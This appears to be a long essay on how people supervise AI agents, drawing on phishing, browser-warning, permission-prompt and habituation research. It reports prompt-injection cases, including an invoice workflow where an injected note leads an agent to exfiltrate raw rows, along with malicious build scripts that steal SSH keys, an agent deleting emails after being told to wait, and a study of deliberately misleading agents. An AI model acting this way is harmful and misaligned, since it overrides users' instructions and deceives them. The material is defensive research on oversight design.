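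A wrong model is useful as long as it leads to the same action as a correct one in the situations a person meets. Wrong models work best for fixed habits, such as always installing updates, where the right action hardly varies. They work badly when the threat changes, as it did with botnets, or when the person has to set something up or interpret an unfamiliar sign. Supervising an agent involves all of these. The user connects the accounts and chooses the settings, and the right response differs from one action to the next.

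### Two beliefs about agents

None of these researchers studied agents, so applying their findings to agents is an inference. The mechanism may still apply, since people generalize what they learn about security from one system to another, as Wash and Rader (2017) report in a project summary also titled *Influencing Mental Models of Security*. For many people, the familiar system most like an agent is a chatbot.

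Suppose someone believes that an agent is a smarter chatbot, as the interviewee who wondered whether a skill was "just a smarter prompt" might have. In this picture, harm arrives as a wrong answer, or because the user typed a secret into the conversation. The precautions that follow are to double-check answers, word requests carefully and avoid pasting in passwords. All of these are worth doing with an agent too, so the belief is not useless. But it leaves out several others:

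- Limiting which files and accounts the agent can open. A chatbot in this picture sees only what the user gives it, whereas an agent may find the password in a file by itself.
- Treating a skill as software, and treating messages from strangers as possible sources of prompt injection.
- Checking for persistent changes, meaning effects that outlast the task.
- Finding out beforehand how to stop the agent other than by telling it to stop.

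Some interviewees believed that an agent will ask before acting, which is harder to fault because it is sometimes true. If they are right, harm comes from wrongly approving a request, so the obvious precaution is to read each request carefully. This works well when the program asks before every risky action, but it doesn't include checking which actions the settings allow without a prompt. People who rely on being asked also have little reason to limit the agent's access in advance, keep backups or review what it did afterward.

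The user would be making a mistake similar to that of someone who waits for a teenage hacker to leave a sign. If no prompt appears, the user concludes that the agent has done nothing important. With prompts turned off, though, the screen looks the same whether the agent is reading a file or deleting it. The belief could also be true on the first day and false a month later, after the user has clicked "always allow" or scheduled an overnight job. The user would get no warning that watching for prompts had stopped working as a precaution.

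Agents may differ from viruses in ways that weaken the parallel. An agent works on tasks the user chose, and some of its mistakes are easy to see, so people may correct their beliefs about it faster than their beliefs about hackers. Researchers could test this by asking people what they believe about an agent before they set it up, then recording which settings they change and what they check. Counting precautions would not be enough, for the same reason as in Thompson and McGill's survey.

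Thompson and McGill suggest that developers learn what users already believe and build systems that match. Developers can do this for users who believe the agent will ask first, by making an enforced prompt the default for any action that would be hard to undo. But no default can match the belief that an agent behaves like a chatbot without taking away the agent's ability to act, so users who believe this would have to change their minds.

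## Why more caution does not mean better judgement

A worried user who doesn't understand an agent can still refuse more of its requests. This will probably stop some unsafe actions, but it will also stop safe ones that the user wanted. If people refuse more after a warning, they may have become better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones, or they may just have become more cautious. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, measures that ability separately from caution.

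### Sensitivity and criterion

An agent asks a user to approve many actions, and the user allows or refuses each one. H is the share of unsafe actions that the user refuses, and F is the share of safe actions that the user refuses. A perfect supervisor would have an H of 100% and an F of 0%.

The theory assumes that each request looks more or less dangerous to the user. *Beyond detection rate* explains the theory with two overlapping curves along a single scale of evidence. For an agent, one curve would show how dangerous safe actions look, and the other how dangerous unsafe actions look. Unsafe actions look more dangerous on average, but a deletion in the middle of a long command may look harmless, and a routine installation may look alarming. The user sets a threshold on the scale and refuses everything above it.

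Two formulas describe the user's decisions:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Comparing raw percentages would be misleading, because going from 89% to 99% takes a much larger shift along the curve than going from 50% to 60%.

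Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It measures how well a person tells unsafe actions from safe ones. Someone who refuses 90% of all requests, safe or unsafe, catches most of the unsafe ones but has a sensitivity of zero. The response criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. The lower c is, the more readily the person refuses. The formulas are the same as in perception experiments such as *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, except that a refusal takes the place of reporting a stimulus.

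In this invented example, 10 of 1,000 actions are unsafe. The table compares a user before and after an alarming warning. The last column shows what might happen if the user instead got a clear description of what each action would change.

| | Before | After an alarming warning | With a clear description instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions refused (H) | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Safe actions refused (F) | 10% | 22% | 10% |
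| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.53 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Unsafe actions caught, out of 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Safe actions wrongly refused, out of 990 | 99 | about 218 | 99 |

Before the warning, z(H) is −0.253 and z(F) is −1.282, so d′ is about 1.03. Afterward they are 0.253 and −0.772, which leaves d′ at about 1.03, so only the criterion has moved. The user makes two more catches, a 50% increase, but also about 119 more wrong refusals, or roughly 60 for each extra catch, so the number of catches alone is a misleading measure of supervision. The clear description adds the same two catches without any extra wrong refusals.

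As users try to catch more unsafe actions, they also have to refuse more safe ones for each one they catch. A user with a sensitivity of 1.03 would have to refuse about 60% of the safe actions, or nearly 600 requests, to catch nine of the ten unsafe ones.

The extra wrong refusals can be worth accepting. The warning in the example does more good than harm if letting one unsafe action through is worse than about 60 wrong refusals, as it might be if the action would empty a bank account. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, compared costs and benefits for phishing, where an attacker sends emails while posing as someone trustworthy. They concluded that changing people's response bias, which the criterion measures, brings a greater net benefit than raising their sensitivity.

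That conclusion may not apply to agents, because wrongly refusing a tool call probably does more harm than ignoring a genuine email. Someone who ignores a genuine email misses one message, and the sender may well write again. Refusing a harmless tool call may stall the whole task or send the agent looking for another route. After a few hundred wrong refusals, the user might also turn the prompts off, and would then have no chance to refuse a harmful call.

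### How well people recognize phishing

Researchers have used these measures on phishing for years. Spotting phishing emails is similar to supervising an agent because both require a person to pick out a few harmful items from many ordinary ones. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) reports two online experiments with two tasks. In the detection task, people decided whether an email was phishing. In the behaviour task, they decided what to do with it.

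*Gone phishin'* (2016), Carnegie Mellon's press release on the study, reports that participants judged 38 emails, half of them phishing, after receiving information about phishing. On average, they identified just over half of the phishing emails but clicked only about a quarter of the phishing links, so they must have avoided some links in emails they thought were genuine. This caution protected them from some of the phishing emails they had misjudged.

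According to Canfield, some participants caught most of the phishing emails because they suspected nearly every email they saw. In a test without genuine emails, they would have looked like experts. People who expected worse consequences from a mistake were less willing to treat an email as legitimate, and an alarming warning would presumably have the same effect. More confident people were better on average at telling phishing from genuine emails, but they were also more willing to treat emails as legitimate.

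Knowing more about security may also affect caution more than judgement. In *The Geometry of Suspicion*, an eye-tracking study, people with higher scores for cybersecurity knowledge missed fewer phishing emails, but they were not significantly better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones. Participants were broadly similar in this ability and differed much more in how readily they judged an email to be phishing. The researchers call for larger samples, so the study could have missed a modest benefit of knowledge.

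People who score high on such a test may not be safer in daily life. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, gave the phishing test to people who had let researchers monitor their home computers over a long period. These participants detected phishing about as well as the 2016 participants, and their scores correlated with how securely they said they intended to behave. But the scores were unrelated to whether their computers contained malicious software or files, or had visited malicious addresses. This is a demanding check, because malware can arrive in many ways that don't involve reading email. The result is still a reason not to assume that people who judge sample agent requests well will supervise their own agent well.

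### A trial of phishing training at work

Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) analysed a randomized trial of this method with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US medical centre. The trial ran for eight months in 2023 and sent each employee one of ten different emails each month.

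The medical centre randomly assigned employees to five groups. In the control group, anyone who clicked the link saw only an error page. In the other four, the click opened a lesson. The lesson was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or specific to the email the person had fallen for. Within each group, people received the emails in different orders, so that an especially convincing email in one month could not distort the comparison.

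Training helped only slightly. The trained groups' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. In a model that adjusted for the email, the month and earlier clicks, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked the link in a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked the one in a message about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. Employees also had to take a security course every year, but those who had taken it recently were not significantly less likely to click than those who had taken it long ago.

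The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. The trial is therefore better evidence about training as employers deliver it than about what people could learn if they paid attention. Employees who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had received one without completing it. But people chose whether to finish, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues found no such benefit from completing a static page, which they take as a sign that the interactive lesson taught something. This is some evidence of learning, though people who finish a quiz may differ from those who click a button at the bottom of a page.

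The trial recorded only clicks on fake emails, so it measured the equivalent of H but not F. Nobody counted how many genuine messages about vacation policy the trained employees ignored. The small improvement could therefore have come from better judgement, more caution or both.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain et al., 2024) compared employees who received lessons with employees who received only deterrent emails, which warned of consequences for failing future tests. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, the lessons worked no better than the deterrents. A deterrent contains no advice on recognizing fake emails, so if it works as well as a lesson, the lesson probably works largely by reminding people to be careful. Reminders might also make people read more closely and so improve their judgement a little, but only a test that includes genuine emails could show this.

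*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found that training was ineffective among 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm.

### Training that did improve judgement

Training can raise sensitivity under better conditions. *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) varied the share of phishing emails used for practice in a laboratory course (25%, 50% or 75%) and the feedback participants received. Some learned only whether each answer was right, while others received detailed feedback. Before and after the course, everyone took a test in which 20% of the emails were phishing.

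Detailed feedback improved people's ability to tell phishing from genuine emails more than feedback on the outcome alone did. The share of phishing emails in the practice set changed how likely people were to call later emails phishing. If this holds for agents, showing users a long series of disasters would mostly change how often they refuse. To judge better, they would need to learn why one command is dangerous and a similar one is harmless.

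*Learning Not to Take the Bait* compared rule-based training, which gives people signs of phishing to look for, with mindfulness training, which in this field generally teaches them to pause and think about what a message is asking them to do. The mindfulness group was better at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones and was also more cautious. Participants received mock phishing emails one week and eight weeks after the training and took another identification test after ten weeks. The mindfulness group's advantage in telling emails apart faded about as quickly as the skill gained from rule-based training, so even good training may need repeating.

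*Phishing in Dark Waters* (Martin, 2019) tested training on employees of the Texas Department of Transportation. Informational training made them less susceptible to phishing, but appeals to fear did not. It also affected sensitivity and response bias differently, which counting clicks alone would not have shown. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

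These studies suggest that good training teaches people how to examine a message, and that telling them how dangerous phishing is helps much less. A person can usually read a whole email before deciding, but an agent's approval prompt may leave out what a command will do, and training can't help a user notice a difference that the screen doesn't show. A later section describes research that also compares approval screens by sensitivity.

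### Developers who know the risks

Surveys of software developers offer more direct evidence about agents. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They asked how carefully the developers reviewed the agents' code, and how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. These included running destructive commands, reading files that contain secrets and connecting to the internet.

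Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% (64 of 105) often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the others, 67% (65 of 97) did, and the difference was not statistically significant. One type was enough to count, so these shares are higher than those for individual types, which ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

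When people approve a type of action without looking, they give the same answer whether the action is safe or not, so their sensitivity for those requests is effectively zero, however good they are at judging code. Wu and colleagues suggest that code is easier to check because a reviewer can see it on the screen and return to it, whereas a developer has to predict the effects of an action that hasn't happened yet. Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve actions without looking for four of the seven types, including destructive commands.

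Developers who knew of past problems with agents were not more careful about approving actions. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% (103 of 147) often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% (20 of 46) of those who reported no such awareness. Developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

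Heavier use, at least as the survey measured it, explains little of the gap. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each developer had used agents, because someone who uses agents all day hears about more incidents and also faces more prompts, and may stop reading them. They also adjusted for how they had recruited each developer. The odds ratio fell only slightly, from 3.02 to 2.76 (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). But the survey did not count prompts, and two people who both use agents daily may see very different numbers of them. Habituation, the decline in attention to a message that people see repeatedly, could still account for some of the difference.

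Some developers may also have shifted their attention from individual requests to the agent's work as a whole. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. A person who follows a run closely may reasonably spend less time on each request, although watching can't stop a command that does its damage in a second. Others may approve quickly because the action is familiar and harmless. The survey covered types of action, not particular requests, so its results don't show which approvals were sensible and which were careless.

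The order of events is also unclear, because careless approval may have caused some of the incidents that developers knew about. People who tend to tick many boxes in a survey might also report both more incidents and more hasty approvals. Wu and colleagues checked for one form of this by leaving out 12 respondents who gave the same answer for all seven types, and the result did not change.

The survey is therefore weak evidence that awareness makes people careless, especially with a comparison group of only 46, but better evidence that awareness does not reliably make them careful. This fits the difference between general risk awareness and operational understanding. A developer may know that an agent once leaked a password but not whether the command now on the screen could do the same. Awareness may not even make users more cautious if they have stopped reading the requests.

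### Noticing that an agent is misleading

Wu and colleagues relied on what developers said about their own habits. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) watched 303 people work with agents set up to mislead them. Each person completed three everyday or professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, and afterward said whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable.

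Each participant saw one of three warnings, chosen at random. The table shows how often participants noticed that something was wrong, counting an answer of "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something wrong |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer shown once at the start | 8.6% |
| A small reminder with every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

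The interrupting alert roughly tripled the share of people who noticed a problem compared with the disclaimer, but three-quarters of those who received the alert still noticed nothing. Just 2.7% of people with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert could correctly describe what was wrong. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the ranking of the three warnings is plausible. Only 24% of people who received the disclaimer remembered seeing it.

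The alert helped more on the task that was easier to check. When people were writing a cover letter, the share who noticed rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert. When they were choosing a way to travel, which meant checking details of the options, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. An interruption gives users a reason to check, but they still have to be able to do so with reasonable effort.

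Warnings can make some users less cautious. Among people who missed the deception, those who saw the reminder or the alert often came away trusting agents more. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety", apparently taking it as a sign that the system was protecting them.

Participants who described themselves as careful were not clearly better at noticing problems. Those who said they frequently double-checked AI output noticed a problem 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the rest. In a separate comparison, the 85 people who noticed something reported slightly more checking than the 218 who did not, but the difference was borderline. Participants with advanced technical skills noticed problems slightly less often than the others under all three warnings.

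The study can't show how much of the improvement was better judgement, because every task involved a misleading agent. Without honest agents for comparison, F can't be measured, so d′ and c can't be calculated. People who saw the alert might also have been suspicious of an agent that was working properly. The rise in correct descriptions is harder to explain by suspicion alone, since a suspicious person still has to work out what is wrong. But the alert appeared only when the output really was suspicious, so it also showed people where to look. In a real product, an alert would sometimes interrupt harmless work, and users would have to judge which alerts to take seriously.

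## What browser warnings and app permissions taught

An agent's approval prompt interrupts people with a technical message and asks them for a security decision. Browsers and phones did this for years before agents existed, and researchers have studied millions of the resulting decisions. Most of this research is about how such messages fail, but one new design led many more people to choose the safe option, even though they understood the danger hardly any better.

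### Where a warning can fail

*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) lists what has to go right between a security message and a safe action. Designers can use it as a checklist before they release a system, or to work out why someone made a mistake. People may skip or repeat some of the steps. The table gives the main steps, with failures that Cranor describes and similar failures with an agent.

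| What the person has to do | Failure with earlier software | Similar failure with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the message | Some people have never seen the lock icon in their browser | The prompt opens behind another window |
| Read enough of it | People close a phishing warning after a glance | The user approves a long command after reading the first few words |
| Understand it | People take a phishing warning for a passing fault with the website | The user can't tell what the command will delete |
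| Believe it | One person reasoned that a site couldn't be that bad if the browser still offered to open it | The user assumes that a product wouldn't offer a dangerous button |
| Judge it relevant | People think their account holds nothing an attacker would want | The user thinks only companies need to worry about leaked files |
| Be able to act | People can't memorize all the passwords that a policy requires | The user is away from the only computer that can stop the agent |
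| Act, and see whether it worked | People change a file's permissions but can't tell who can now open it | The user refuses a request but can't tell whether the agent got the same result another way |

Better wording might help someone who misunderstands a prompt, but it would not have helped Yue. She understood the problem but could not stop the agent from her phone.

Misunderstanding a warning doesn't always lead to harm. In one study that Cranor discusses, the people who mistook a phishing warning for a temporary error kept going back to the email and clicking the link. The browser blocked the page each time, so they never reached the fake site.

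Cranor advises designers to consider first whether the software needs to prompt the user at all. Early antivirus programs prompted users to decide what to do about every virus, whereas later ones repaired or quarantined infected files automatically. A prompt makes sense when the user has information the software lacks, such as whether an attachment is suspicious in a particular context.

### A permission list that few people read

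In 2011, just before installing an app, Android phones listed the permissions it requested, such as access to the camera, contacts or text messages. Users could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues (*Android Permissions*, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop. They introduced themselves only as computer science students so that participants would not be more careful than usual.

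Few people in either group paid attention to the list. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, 4 of 24 participants looked at them, 10 knew they were there but didn't look, and 10 didn't know the page listed permissions. Three of those who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. About 90% of apps requested permissions, so the presence of a list didn't indicate that an app was unusual.

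Survey participants also answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. Only 8 of 302 got all three right. The scoring was strict, since a correct answer had to include every right option and no wrong ones, and 53% of answers included at least one right option. But the 25 coffee-shop participants also did badly on a simpler question, whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, which was no better than guessing.

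The layout of the list caused some of these mistakes. Android printed broad headings in larger type above the permissions themselves. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as understood what it did. The list also didn't mention what an app could not do. To know that an app can't send texts, a user has to know that Android has a separate permission for texting and notice that it is missing. Even a participant who had done some Android programming got this wrong. Agent users face the same difficulty when a settings page lists only what the agent may do.

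In the survey, 56.7% of participants said they had once decided against an app because of its permissions. When the researchers asked for details in person, only 5 of 25 people could describe such a decision. Two of those five had explained permissions very poorly. People can evidently act on permissions they don't understand, but they may reject harmless apps as a result.

Felt and colleagues recommended that permissions describe risks instead of resources. Android could replace "full Internet access", for example, with "use your data plan".

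### From installation to use

Android originally asked for permissions at installation because its developers feared that frequent prompts during use would teach people to press "OK" every time. But most people dismissed the list at installation too, and they had to decide before seeing how the app would use each permission. In 2015, Android began asking for sensitive permissions when an app first needed them.

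This change made it easier for users to connect a request with its purpose. A map app that asks for the phone's location after the user taps "find me" has an obvious reason, while a flashlight app that asks for contacts does not. Users could also refuse one permission and still use the app. Felt and colleagues had advised against letting users decide on each permission separately until people understood permissions better, because they expected the extra decisions to add complexity but not control.

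In-use prompts still left users unsure what they were allowing. A request for contacts names only the resource, so the user has to guess whether the app will look up one friend or copy the whole address book to a company's server. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) points out that users also tend to get several requests in a row when they first open an app.

In-use prompts probably work less well for agents than for apps. A phone user has often just tapped something that explains the request, whereas an agent makes requests partway through a plan that the user didn't write, perhaps while the user is doing something else. If the agent asks to read a settings file at the fourteenth step, the task may require the file or a prompt injection may have caused the request, and the timing does little to help the user tell which.

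Felt and colleagues also pointed to designs that avoid a separate prompt by making permission part of something the user does anyway. For instance, choosing a photo to send can give an app access to that photo and no others. An agent could similarly be restricted to the files the user attached to the request. This would limit the damage from many small tasks, but someone who wanted a whole inbox sorted would still have to give the agent access to all of it.

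### What people do with real browser warnings

Early laboratory studies suggested that people ignore most browser warnings. In one, between 55% and 100% of participants continued past a warning, depending on the browser and the website. But when other researchers repeated the study, more than 40% of their participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) therefore measured what people did on their own computers. It covered about 25.4 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013, shown to Chrome and Firefox users who shared usage statistics.

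The browsers warned about sites that spread harmful software, fake sites used for phishing, and connections that might not be private. The table shows how often people clicked through each warning to reach the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings of every kind except Chrome's connection warning. Accuracy probably explains part of the difference. The browsers' shared list of harmful and phishing sites was almost never wrong, whereas connection warnings often appeared because someone had misconfigured a harmless website. Anyone who had clicked through several connection warnings without trouble had some reason to do it again.

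The difference between the browsers is harder to interpret. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, but Chrome showed the warning again at every visit, so one favourite site could add many clicks to Chrome's total. Chrome also blocked some important sites with no option to continue. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this blocking could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the two browsers' connection warnings. The Firefox figure also came from people testing an early version of the browser.

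People seemed to pay less attention to warnings they saw often. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, and Chrome's most common connection warning appeared when the browser didn't trust a certificate's issuer. People clicked through 81.8% of these warnings, compared with 57.4% of the rarer warnings about expired certificates, and they decided faster on the common ones. They opened the "Help me understand" explanation for only 1.6% of Chrome's connection warnings, so designers can't rely on a link to explain an unclear message.

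Technical skill didn't seem to make people more careful. Users of Linux, an operating system popular with technical people, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux gives no extra protection against phishing, so its users had no obvious reason to feel safer. But Akhawe and Felt didn't measure skill directly, and people who choose Linux may differ in other ways.

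### Safer choices without better understanding

Google then redesigned Chrome's connection warning. The team mainly wanted people to understand the warning, but wanted even those who didn't to leave the site (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, *Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015).

The old text used technical terms such as "security certificate" and "security credentials". The researchers replaced it with the heading "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about attackers who might steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. They used 7,537 answers to one-question surveys to compare this text with the warnings in four browsers.

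In one question, people had to choose whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email, which was correct, or infect the computer with malware. With the new text, 49.2% answered correctly, up from 37.7% with Chrome's old text but no better than guessing. People also overestimated how much data was at risk. With the new text, 65% thought that ignoring a warning on a bank's website could expose everything on a list that included documents on their own computer. Only 18% chose bank statements alone, the same share as with the old text. But with either text, people rated an attack as more likely during online banking than while watching films.

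For a month in 2014, the researchers showed four versions of the warning to some users of Chrome's test releases.

| Text | Visual design | Chose not to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, with a grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, with a yellow background | 53.3% |

Google's redesigned browser warning showed the safe choice as a bright blue button and hid the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". The design nearly doubled the share of people who chose safety, while the new text on its own made almost no difference. Google then released the grey version of the design to everyone. The share who chose safety rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later. Each figure is based on more than 20 million warnings.

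The experiment didn't separate the effects of the blue button and the hidden link. Akhawe and Felt had found little sign that extra clicks alone deter people. Felt and colleagues suggest that people may assume a hidden option is not recommended.

Good design can therefore improve behaviour without improving understanding. But the researchers couldn't tell which warnings were about real attacks, so they don't know whether people became better at telling attacks from false alarms. The new design may only have made people more likely to heed any warning, which signal detection theory calls a change in response criterion. That would still be useful in a browser, because someone who leaves a harmless site usually loses little. Some people may also have missed the hidden link and thought they couldn't continue, or switched to another browser. The researchers found no complaints in Chrome's help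 centre about a missing link, but they couldn't count the people who switched.

### How repetition wears a warning down

Habituation begins quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas fell sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and kept falling after that. The decline was smaller for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time.

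In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues tested whether the drop in attention to repeated warnings lasts. They scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. The decline was smaller for warnings whose appearance changed. But participants saw 160 images of warnings a day while lying in a scanner, which is far from normal use.

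The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students, who installed and ranked three apps each weekday on their own phones. The apps came from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Beforehand, the students had to pass a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, including charging a credit card and deleting photos. About half of the students always saw permission warnings with the same design, and the rest saw designs that kept changing. Both groups began by refusing 87% of the apps that requested a forbidden permission. By the end, the group with the unchanging design refused 55%, compared with 76% for the other group.

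The students still saw the danger when they stopped refusing. At the end of the study they rated the forbidden permissions as far more worrying than the safe ones. They saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, so even a modest number can be enough for habituation. Habituation may not explain the whole decline, since the students were also earning money and course credit for finishing the task and may have noticed that nothing bad happened when they broke the rule. But those reasons applied to both groups, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that repeating the same design matters.

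People can also become habituated to a warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which habituation to a frequent, harmless notification carried over to a security warning that appeared only once. The effect was stronger when the two looked alike. A later journal article with the same title reports that designers can reduce the effect by making warnings look different or require a different response. If an agent uses the same dialog box for every request, the habit of approving harmless file reads could carry over to a request to erase a backup.

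### Would the same design work for an agent?

Chrome's new warning could protect people who didn't understand it because the default was safe, the warning was rare, and the browser could already identify the safer option. An agent's approval prompt only partly meets these conditions.

Chrome blocked the page before showing the warning, so a person who did nothing or closed the tab was safe. An approval prompt can likewise hold an action until the user answers, but this protects users only from actions that trigger a prompt. Refusing can also cause problems. If an agent has moved half of a photo collection to a new disk and the user refuses the next command, the photos may end up split between two places.

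Keeping warnings rare is much harder. Most Chrome users saw a connection warning once a month or less, which probably helped the new design stay effective. An agent that asks before every tool call could prompt its user more often in an afternoon than Chrome warned most users in a year. Changing the prompt's appearance might slow habituation, but among students who saw changing designs, refusals still fell by 11 percentage points in three weeks. Asking less often would probably help more, if the program can work out which requests to leave out.

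The greatest difficulty is that the program usually can't determine which option is safer. Chrome's designers could highlight the same button for everyone because leaving the site was the safer choice even if the warning might be a false alarm. An agent's program can detect that a command will delete 300 emails, but not necessarily whether the user wants them deleted. The agent was wrong to delete emails from Yue's inbox because she had asked it to wait, but the same commands would have been right for someone who had asked for a clear-out. If designers highlighted "Deny" on every prompt, users would probably refuse more unsafe actions but also many more safe ones. Highlighting "Allow" would make every request easier to approve, including the dangerous ones.

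A few actions may meet all three conditions, such as paying someone the user has never paid before or erasing the only backup. These should be rare, and a short delay to check them usually does little harm. A distinctive screen that makes refusal the easy choice might protect even users who don't understand the command, though designers would have to test this with agents. For most other actions, the program has to prompt the user because only the user knows what they wanted, but the user can't give a useful answer without knowing what the action will do.

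## Approving actions one at a time

Most agent products leave some security decisions to the user while the agent works. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found approval prompts in 15. But a prompt often leaves out what the action will do and how it relates to the agent's earlier steps.

### The command but not its effect

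Before an agent runs a command, the approval prompt usually shows the command's text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines how this and other safeguards fail. It collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and mostly from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm. The rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone.

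The researchers looked for causes in the model, in the program around it and in the user's review of its requests. One report could have several causes. Problems with user review were among the causes in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, for instance by turning on "YOLO mode", a setting that lets the agent do everything without asking. In 31, the requests for approval were uninformative. At least six reports involved both problems.

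One uninformative prompt was a request for approval to run "python3 setup.py". Many Python projects include a script called setup.py that installs them, so the command looks like the expected next step to someone who has asked an agent to get a project running. But the command contains only the script's name, and approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run. The prompt would look the same if that code copied the user's passwords. To find out what the code does, the user would have to open the script and understand it.

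Even that may not be enough. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs "cargo build", the standard command for building a program in the Rust language, on a project that relies on a malicious component written by someone else. Even if the project's own code is harmless, the component reads the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and alters the command line's settings.

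Longer commands contain more information but are hard to read. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt displayed a short program that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. One of the answers also let Codex run the same editing command in future without asking. A user who chose it to save time would have approved more than the replacement they asked for.

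People post about failures, so the reports can't show how often prompts prevent damage. The 80 automatic approvals also aren't evidence that users would have refused if asked. A language model labelled most of the reports, although the researchers first labelled 100 by hand and reviewed the model's work. The counts are therefore rough, but the setup.py problem doesn't depend on them, because a program that has only the text of a command can't show the user what the command will do.

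A program can find out what a command does by running it and holding back the changes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts or discards them. The user can then review the changes together at the end instead of approving each command. The researchers tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. But YoloFS can't undo sending a file to someone or reading a password, so it still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

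### The next step but not the history

A user can know exactly what an action will do and still miss what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in one supplier's note leads the agent to create a file called report.csv that contains the individual rows of the invoices. Next, the agent requests permission to send this file to the auditor.

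The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file's name is unremarkable. A user who checks all three will find nothing wrong, yet sending the file breaks the user's own restriction. To see why, the user has to connect the pending request with the original instruction and the step that created the file, and a prompt that shows only the next step leaves out both.

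Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen helps people make this connection. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens:

- **Conventional:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact details:** the description plus the precise details of the request, such as the file and the recipient.
- **Full log:** all of this, plus the user's original restriction and a list of the agent's earlier steps in order of time.
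- **Consequence:** the same facts as the full log, but with one statement of the combined effect above the buttons and links to the steps behind it.

For the invoices, the consequence screen showed that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the approved auditor. It did not label this as forbidden, so participants still had to compare the action with the restriction.

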